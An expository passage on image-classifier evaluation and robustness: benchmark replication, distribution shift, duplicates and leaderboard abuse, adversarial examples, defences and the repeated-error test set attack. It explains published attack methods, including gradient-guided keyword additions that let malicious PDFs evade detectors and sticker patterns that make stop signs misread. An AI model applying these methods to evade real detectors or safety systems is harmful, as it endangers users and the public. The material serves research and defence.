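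Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why years of reusing test sets did so little harm, and say that their data don't favour either. Researchers may take notice only of clear improvements, which limits how much information leaks out of the test set. Or the models that people train may be so similar that there is little chance of picking one that scores well by luck.

### Noise in the matching and missing labels

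On ImageNet, the selection frequency turned out to matter enormously. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using pictures that more of the workers had selected:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
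| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All of these pictures came from Flickr, and the researchers had checked every label by hand. Yet selecting different pictures from among them changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet.

So the main result depends on having matched the selection frequencies correctly, and Engstrom and colleagues argue that the match was off. A picture's true selection frequency can only be estimated from the choices of ten or so workers. They compare the problem to two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you toss every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that came up heads each time, the two piles look the same. When you toss them again, only about half of the fair coins land heads.

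Flickr's raw search results contain many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. When eight workers out of ten select a picture, that high count is therefore more likely to be due to chance if the picture comes from Flickr than if it comes from ImageNet. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues work through, the matched set is a mixture. A share n/(n + α + β) is distributed like ImageNet and the rest like unfiltered Flickr, where n is the number of workers and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. With ten workers and their illustrative values of α = β = 2, 29% of the new set would follow the unfiltered distribution.

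They then showed each picture to 40 workers. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the original experiment had put the new ones slightly ahead. They also found signs of the bias in Recht and colleagues' data, where matching with five workers instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14. After correcting for the bias with a statistical model of the true frequencies, they attributed about 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop to the mismatch, which left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained.

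The correction also lowered the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. That weakens the argument against overuse, because the slope would also be 1 if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The new slope isn't evidence for overuse either, since the line still doesn't flatten.

Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new pictures were harder, but they don't show that the models' wrong answers were actually right. Four in five workers still accepted a typical new picture, and a shopkeeper or security guard who uses a model can't limit what the public sends to pictures with a high selection frequency.

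Another objection is that many of the errors are not errors, because ImageNet accepts only one label per picture. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models by comparing the k valid labels of each picture with the model's k highest-ranked answers. The gap between the old and new sets shrank substantially, and they attribute the gap to the larger share of pictures with several valid labels in the new set. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of the new images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more.

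The drop, though, depends on the difference between the sets. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate, from samples of 1,000 images each, that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones have several labels. Even if models got every single-label image right and every multi-label image wrong, that difference would lower accuracy by only 4.4 points. On that estimate, the larger share of multi-label images could explain less than two fifths of the average drop of 11.7 points.

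### People on the old and new images

If the new images are simply harder, people should find them harder too. Recht and colleagues tested this on a small scale with CIFAR-10. They took roughly the 5% of images in each set that the most models misclassified, mixed them together, and had nine graduate students label them. The students did slightly better on the new images, by 0.8 points on average.

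*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger test on ImageNet a year later. Three of the researchers first reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on 40,683 old and new images, and marked each as right or wrong. Either "desk" or "laptop" could then count as right for a picture of a desk with a laptop on it. Five of the researchers next trained themselves on the 1,000 classes, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog show judge. They then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order, with 100 example pictures of each class to refer to. The median time for the whole task was 36 hours.

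The table gives the share of answers that named something really in the picture, for all classes and for the 590 classes of inanimate objects:

| | All, old | All, new | Objects, old | Objects, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
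| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

No person's overall score changed by more than one point between the original and new test sets, while every model lost between 5 and 8 points. Because the scoring accepts any valid label, images with several valid labels can't fully explain the models' drop. With 1,000 images per set, each person's difference is uncertain by about two points, so people may also do slightly worse on the new set, but not by as much as ResNet-50.

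This is also the best available answer to Engstrom and colleagues, though it is incomplete. The new pictures may well be harder for a hurried worker paid by the grid, whereas the five researchers were specialists who sometimes spent 40 minutes on one image. Three of them had reviewed the same images before and relied on a six-month break to forget them, though the other two had not, and their results look the same. But the pattern also holds for easy pictures. On new images that the five typically labelled within a minute, each of them was right at least 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best model.

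The results also weaken the 2015 claims that models had reached human level. All five people beat that year's models by 3 to 9 points, and the best of them roughly matched the best model of 2020. The models still did better on animals, especially dogs. Of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. There were only ten images that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

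### Unusual backgrounds and viewpoints

Whereas Recht and colleagues had tried to keep everything the same, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected photographs for *ObjectNet* with randomised backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. In ordinary photographs these are correlated with the object, so a model can score well by recognising the kitchen instead of the kettle. The accuracy of object recognition models was 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks.

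Barbu and colleagues released no training images with the test. They reasoned that collecting training and test data separately may prevent correlations between the two that large models can exploit and people can't see (quoted in TechTalks, *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks*, 2019). They deliberately gave up the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption to measure performance in conditions closer to real use.

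Part of the drop on ObjectNet came from how the test was run. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) points out that the original test showed models whole scenes with several objects in them. When Borji showed the models only the labelled object, he recovered about 10–15% of the lost performance, but he still concluded that performance drops drastically on these pictures. The drop is therefore real, though its size is open to dispute. It is also much larger than the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet, as one would expect if performance falls further the more the pictures depart from the collectors' habits.

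An attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to use any of these variations and can just lay the object on its side somewhere unusual. ObjectNet gives an average over random arrangements, so an attacker who tried several and kept the one the model handled worst would do more harm than that average suggests.

### Duplicates and repeated submissions

Benchmarks can also violate the independence part of the assumption. While removing copies from their own set, Recht and colleagues noticed that about 800 of the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of training images, for example the same object in the same pose with a different zoom or tint. Most models classify between 99% and 100% of these correctly because they were trained on nearly identical images.

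Suppose duplicates make up 8% of the test set, and a model scores 93% overall and gets all of them right. Its accuracy a on the other images then satisfies 0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08, which gives a ≈ 92.4%. The duplicates raised its score by 0.6 points, far too little to explain a drop of 8 points. They cut its error rate by about one twelfth, and that fraction is the same for any model that gets all the duplicates right.

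Barz and Denzler searched for duplicates more systematically in *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020). By their criteria, 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, had a duplicate in the corresponding training set. The 3.3% and 8% figures for CIFAR-10 differ because they use different standards for how alike two images must be to count as duplicates.

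The test set can also influence the model through the people developing it. ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of their main test set secret and scored entries on a server that allowed each team two submissions a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in about six months. They barred the team from submitting for a year. Baidu had claimed a top-5 error of 4.58%, which would have been a record.

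On 100,000 images, a measured error rate near 4.6% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. If somebody submits 200 equally good models that make unrelated errors, the luckiest will have a measured error rate about 0.18 points below its true rate. Real models share many of their errors, which makes the gain from luck smaller, but a team that uses each score to design its next entry can gain more than it would from luck alone. A gain of 0.18 points is tiny compared with the 11 points that models lost on new images, but it is more than the 0.16 points by which He and colleagues had claimed to surpass human performance that February, so it was enough to decide who could announce a record.

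### How well the old score predicts the new one

Old test scores are still useful for choosing between models. The best model on the old CIFAR-10 test was also the best on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern well beyond these two benchmarks, including in satellite images and in wildlife photographs from new locations. Models that did better on data like their training data also did better on the shifted data, usually with a clear linear relationship between the two accuracies. Exceptions included some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals.

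Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines might appear, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s. Let the classifier be right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over them gives

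accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides leaves a linear function of s. Two test sets with different values of μ and σ give two linear functions of the same skill, so each is a linear function of the other. The models therefore fall on a straight line when plotted on this scale. Harder images move the line without changing the models' order along it.

A model can score above the line if it learns from a different kind of data, though more data alone doesn't guarantee it. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, FixRes lost 5.9 points on the new images despite having trained on a billion Instagram pictures, about a thousand times as many as ImageNet provides. AdvProp, which had no such extra data, lost 5.3. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored above the line. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural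 Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested it without training it on ImageNet's labels. It scored 76.2% on the old ImageNet images and 70.1% on the new ones, where Recht and colleagues' line predicts 64.4%. On ObjectNet it scored 72.3%, against 32.6% for a conventional network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

CLIP's results suggest that much of the drop in accuracy came from learning patterns specific to one dataset, and that models with broader training depend less on such patterns. The 5 to 6 points that multimodal language models gained from corrected labels in 2026 are consistent with this explanation. But it is getting harder to test, because the rebuilt ImageNet has been public since 2019 and developers now train on enormous scrapes of the web, so current models may have already trained on its images.

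The line also depends on test images being chosen without regard to what any particular classifier gets wrong. The model above assumes this, and also that an image's difficulty is the same for every classifier. Recht and colleagues enforced the first condition by keeping classifiers away from the new images until the collection was complete. They also tested a CIFAR-10 model that other researchers had trained to withstand small adversarial changes. It fell almost exactly on the same line as the rest, so that training did not help it with a non-adversarial change of data. Nor does good accuracy on a new test set show that a classifier will withstand an attacker, because an attacker runs the classifier first and keeps only the images that it gets wrong.

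## Experiments with inputs chosen to be misclassified

Since 2013, researchers have used a classifier's calculations to find inputs it misclassifies. Networks that misread one or two ordinary test digits in a hundred failed on most or all of the digits these researchers altered.

### Malware and handwritten digits

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. The researchers trained classifiers to detect PDF files that carry malware. Each classifier took as input about 100 numbers recording how often different keywords occurred in the file's structure. The researchers had 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, trained on half of them, and set the threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate files raised a false alarm.

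An attacker has to get a malicious file past the detector without breaking the file. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues permitted only additions. They chose the additions by gradient descent, repeatedly calculating how a small change in each keyword count would affect the detector's score and making the change that lowered the score fastest.

After 5 to 10 keyword additions, a linear classifier missed almost every malicious file. It computes a weighted sum of the keyword counts, with the same weights for every file, so the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight did most to make a file look legitimate. In most cases that was "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files. The attack worked nearly as well without direct access to the classifier. The researchers submitted 100 files to it, trained a copy on its answers and attacked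 the copy. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their scores barely changed around many malicious files and gradient descent could not find a direction to move in. Adding a term to the attack's objective that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones largely solved this problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a wrong label of their choice. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves

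minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they used an approximate search that trades the length of r against the network's loss on the label l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The search succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet labelled the altered ImageNet photographs "ostrich", although pixel values had changed by an average of only 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in a digital image. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.063 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

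The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and altered test digits until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network got 5.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.4% of digits altered with random noise of similar size. When the changes were enlarged to an average of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. This matters for security because an attacker who can't see a model can train another and make images that fool it, which may also fool the hidden model. Goodfellow cites a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images altered to fool four ImageNet networks at once reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%.

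Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do so well on a test set and still misclassify inputs very close to practically every test image. They suggested that these inputs might lie in "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never includes an input from one, but so widespread that there is one near every image. They said they did not know how common such errors were.

### Why a chosen change does more than a random one

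A linear classifier shows why deliberately chosen changes can affect a score more than random changes of the same size. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, and the sign of this score decides the class. An attacker can change each input by 0.01. If he raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, every change increases the score, which rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If he picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.03.

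The attacker's advantage over chance is therefore the square root of the number of inputs, which is 32 here. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the advantage is 388. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalise this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An attacker who can change each of n inputs by ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. This shift grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε.

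They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. If that is right, a very cheap attack should work. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates the slope of the model's loss J with respect to every input, keeps only the signs, and moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

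Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and η for the change. The method needs only one pass through the calculation that training already uses.

| Model | Task | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 or 7 | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
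| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered digits. A change of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, is plainly visible, but nearly all MNIST pixels represent either ink or blank paper, and people can easily read the altered digits.

The success of such a simple attack doesn't prove that networks are linear. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured where these regions end. Images and their altered copies lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation. The arithmetic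 of aligned and random changes still holds for any linear classifier, but it is only an approximation for a deep network.

### A stop sign with stickers

A camera may not register changes of less than one brightness step, so such changes are no use against it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed changes that would survive being printed and photographed outdoors. They wanted a classifier to label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45".

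The researchers photographed signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then made more variants by cropping the pictures and changing their brightness. They used a program to search for a single colour pattern that made the wrong label likely across the whole collection, penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first let the pattern cover the entire sign but favoured solutions that changed few pixels. This showed which areas the classifier depended on. They then repeated the search with the pattern confined to patches in those areas, shaped to look like graffiti.

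They tested two classifiers that they had built themselves, one trained on 17 kinds of American sign (91% accurate on its test set) and the other on the German signs from the 2011 competition, with American stop signs swapped in (95.7%). For the second classifier, the wrong label they wanted was "Speed Limit 80". The table shows how often each attack produced exactly the label they wanted:

| Alteration | Classifier | From 15 fixed positions | From a moving car |
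|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier recognised the unaltered sign in every photograph and video frame. The same method worked on a standard ImageNet network, which labelled a microwave with one sticker on it as a "phone" from nine of ten positions.

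These percentages come from repeated photographs of a few signs. Even if the 15 positions were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%, and pictures of the same sign on the same day are not independent. The car's speed never exceeded 20 mph. The researchers also had full access to the classifiers' parameters and cropped every picture by hand to match the ones they had used in the design. With partly random cropping, the black and white stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though the classifiers were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

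A car would first need a detector to find the sign in the scene. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the attack did not work on the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had since extended it to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a sticker with dots on the camera instead of tampering with each sign.

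### The usual measure of robustness

Printing stickers is slow, so most research uses a simpler game on existing test sets. The researcher draws a labelled example (x, y) from D, the attacker adds any change η from a permitted set S, and the model loses if it gives a wrong label. Its *robust error* is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over η in S of 1{ f(x + η) ≠ y } ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. This is an average over starting points and a worst case over changes. In the most common version, S contains every change that moves no single input by more than ε, and researchers call this set a *norm ball*.

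These experiments cap the size of each change at ε, mainly to save labour. If a change is small enough, the original label still applies, so nobody has to relabel millions of altered images. Ideally, ε would be as large as possible without changing the correct answer. Goodfellow says many people wrongly believe that the changes should be imperceptible.

How well limiting the size of a change to an input works depends on how size is measured. Goodfellow added random noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel of an MNIST digit, which left it readable. The noise had a Euclidean length of 4.8, but one particular 4 and one particular 9 were only 2.83 apart. A limit on Euclidean length that allows the harmless noise would therefore also let an attacker turn that 4 into that 9. When size was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the noise was 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits (excluding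 1s) was 0.76 apart.

Robust error lets the attacker move inputs only a short distance from points drawn from D. The stop sign with stickers and the apple in the mesh bag both lie outside the usual norm ball. The starting points are also still drawn independently from D, so a model with errors near 5% of them has a robust error of 5%, even though an attacker who can choose and repeat inputs could make it fail every time.

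Finding the true maximum over S is usually impractical, so researchers run a particular attack and count its successes. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the success rate of an attack fixed in advance, and 10,000 test images are still enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.4 points. But a better attack may find errors that this one missed, and running the same attack on more images wouldn't reveal them.

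Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticise researchers for defending against small changes in the name of security without identifying an attacker who has to keep changes small. They list five rules an attacker might face. The strictest gives the attacker a random starting point and requires changes that nobody can detect. Under the second, changes can be obvious if they preserve the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A third kind of attacker can send anything that would not arouse suspicion, such as an innocent-sounding advertisement that makes a voice assistant unlock a door. Malware, which falls under the fourth rule, can take any form as long as it still runs. The loosest rule allows any input. The standard measure,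 robust error, is closest to the strictest rule, so a low robust error is little evidence of security against attackers who have more freedom.

### Features that predict well and are easy to alter

The linear classifier example doesn't explain why training would produce weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training for accuracy on D causes the weakness, because D contains patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse.

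A small extension of the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the 1,000 inputs is 0.005y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of any one input matches the label only 54% of the time. A classifier that multiplies each input by 0.1 and adds the results gets a score that averages 0.5y, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The score's sign is wrong only 0.08% of the time, and no other rule has a lower error rate on this D. But an attacker who moves every input by 0.01 against the label shifts the average score to −0.5y and raises the error rate to 99.92%.

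Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one on D. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the attacker makes the worst permitted change δ, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will learn useful features whether or not they are robust. In the example, the sum of the inputs is very useful but not at all robust.

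Their main experiment tested whether real images contain such features. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that class. They then changed the label to match. To a person, the result was a training set in which a picture of a dog might have the label "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels:

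| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. In that version, every dog was labeled "cat", for example, so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would have called the test dogs cats. Only the patterns that the small alterations added could lead it to the right answers.

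In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network already trained to be robust. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had almost no robustness. Networks trained on similar data will also learn similar fragile features, which helps to explain why attacks carry over between models. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

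The experiments show that fragile, useful features exist, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they were as good as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

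### Ordinary errors in many dimensions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues offered a rival explanation that doesn't rely on special features. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), they argued that if a model sometimes misclassifies randomly perturbed images, geometry alone implies that it also misclassifies some image close to the original.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from an image, and we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. Only the part of the noise in the direction of the boundary affects whether the model fails. That part also has standard deviation σ, so the model fails with probability Φ(−d/σ). If σ is 0.1 and the model fails 1% of the time, then d is about 0.23. In a photograph with 150,528 input values, the noise has a length of about 39. The nearest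 error is therefore about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is, although the model gets 99% of those copies right.

The MNIST results from Szegedy and colleagues allow a rough check. An average change of 0.063 over 784 pixels has a length of about 1.8. If the boundary were flat and at that distance, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would cause errors about 4% of the time, but the actual rate was 49%. Noise thus caused more errors than the nearby adversarial examples would suggest, so hidden pockets are not needed to explain why an error was so close. The comparison is loose because it uses averages over images at different distances from the boundary.

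*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier paper by Gilmer and colleagues, makes a similar argument with synthetic data. The two classes are points on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, so the correct class is always known and researchers can generate unlimited examples. Gilmer and colleagues still found misclassified points close to ordinary ones in models with a test error below 10⁻⁸.

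In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a typical point is about 0.25 away from a cap that covers one part in 10⁸ of the surface, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. A cap is the best case for the defender because no other arrangement of errors with the same total area is farther away on average. Confirming with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million random examples without a mistake.

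The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the cause is fragile features, engineers have to stop the model from using them, even if that makes it less accurate. If it is ordinary error, reducing errors on noisy images should also reduce errors within an attacker's reach. The number of dimensions can't fully explain the errors, because the rebuilt training images had as many pixels as the originals and produced a much more robust network. But that network may also have made fewer errors on noisy images, in which case both explanations would fit. Under either explanation, a model can have a low error rate on D and still have an error near almost every input.

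### Adversarial training and certified defences

*Adversarial training* applies the attack during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on copies altered with the fast gradient sign method, making new copies as the network changed. On MNIST, the error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In one of their networks, the error on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the linear example, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% on altered digits in two versions.

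However, the protection was narrow. According to Goodfellow's 2018 lecture, the network withstood the attack it had trained on but failed against attacks that used more computation. Later versions of this training use a stronger attack that takes many small steps. A model that Madry and colleagues trained this way held up well on MNIST when researchers limited how much each pixel could change. It failed when they limited the sum of the changes instead, which let them alter a few pixels a lot.

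This kind of training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and the argument about features explains why. Suppose the example with 1,000 weak inputs has one more input, which is always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time, and is far too large for a change of 0.01 to disguise. A classifier that uses only this input has a 5% error rate with or without an attack. A classifier that uses the sum of the weak inputs has an error rate of 0.08% without an attack and 99.92% with one. A robust classifier therefore has to give up most of the help from the weak inputs. This trade-off isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution on which a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

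RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Its main test on CIFAR-10 lets attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy on this test with a model that scored about 94% on unaltered images. After a decade of work, small changes could still more than quadruple the error rate of a model trained to resist them. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was also lower than the 98.4% that the best conventional model had reached in 2018.

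A *certified defence* proves that no errors exist within a given distance of an image, instead of searching for them. Szegedy and colleagues described the basic idea in 2013. For each layer of a network, they calculated an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change to its input. The whole network can magnify a change by at most the product of these limits, so if the product is small enough, no small change can alter the answer. For AlexNet, the product of their eight figures is about 790,000, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. The proof can fail in this way even when no attack exists.

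Newer methods do better. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images against any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 input values, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step.

A certificate can rule out a better attack within its limits, which no experiment can do. But Goodfellow points out that every certificate available when he spoke applied to one particular norm ball. He had hoped that some simple method would solve the problem inside the ball and also protect against changes outside it. Instead, the methods that did best optimised directly for the benchmark, and their protection did not extend beyond it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested fits this pattern, because its training gave it no advantage on newly collected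 images.

### When a defence is worth its cost

If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy, whether to use it depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share p of all inputs are adversarial and every error costs the same. A defence that loses L points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points on adversarial ones is worthwhile if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + G).

Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet model with one that used *adversarial logit pairing*, a form of adversarial training that also rewards the network for producing similar outputs for an image and its altered copy. The break-even point was 7.1%, which implies a gain of about 13 points under attack for each point of ordinary accuracy lost. At every value of p, one of these two models was more accurate than a third model with standard adversarial training.

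The calculation assumes that p is the same whichever model the owner picks, although Goodfellow notes that attackers may target weaker models more often. He also warns that accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reported such an attack on this defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.6% with changes of the size the defence was meant to withstand.

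That result greatly weakens the case for the defence. If the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 points, for example, the original break-even point corresponded to a gain of about 26 points under attack. With an accuracy of 0.6% under attack, the gain can't exceed 0.6 points, even if the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. The defence would then be worthwhile only if at least 77% of all inputs were adversarial.

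## The test set attack and the arithmetic of repeating one error

An attacker can use stickers or gradient descent to make a model fail on inputs it would otherwise get right. If he doesn't care which input fails, he needs neither, because any model with a non-zero error rate already gets some ordinary inputs wrong. He sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then resends that input as often as he likes. He needs only some examples whose correct labels he knows and a view of the model's answers.

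This is called the *test set attack*, a name that dates from 2018. Goodfellow used it in his lecture, and Gilmer and colleagues described a version without the repetition, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will misclassify the example he happens to receive. They proposed it as a litmus test for defences against small changes. Every defence they surveyed failed, because each reported some errors on its test set. Many of the defences had also raised the test error, which made them more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model.

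### How long the attack takes

Goodfellow worked out the effect of repetition in his 2019 research agenda. Suppose the attacker draws inputs independently from D and the model's error rate is r. The number of tries up to and including the first mistake then follows a geometric distribution, with an average of 1/r. If the attacker can send m inputs in all, he has about m − 1/r left once he has found his mistake, and every one of them will produce an error. The share of wrong answers is therefore about

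(m − 1/r) / m.

Goodfellow's example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who can send 10,000 inputs, the size of the test set. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an input the model gets wrong, then sends that same input for the remaining 9,950. Including the first mistake, the model gives 9,951 wrong answers, an error rate of 99.51%. The formula gives 99.50% because it leaves out the first mistake. Honest users sending 10,000 images would get about 200 wrong answers.

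An attacker can also shorten the search by raising r. Goodfellow suggests doing this with adversarial examples made on another model, but cruder changes may be enough. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits and tested them on Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the best defence for that dataset at the time. The median number of tries before an error was 6. If every digit were equally vulnerable, that would correspond to an error rate between 11% and 13%. A white-box attacker can search entirely on his own copy of the model, so that the first input he sends to the live system is one he already knows it gets wrong.

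### Very low error rates

Goodfellow uses the formula to calculate that a fixed model would need an r of roughly 10⁻⁴ to keep the attacker's share of errors down to 5% over 10,000 inputs. He doubts that this is possible for many tasks because of the *Bayes error rate*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on D. This rate is above zero when some inputs don't contain enough information to determine their label.

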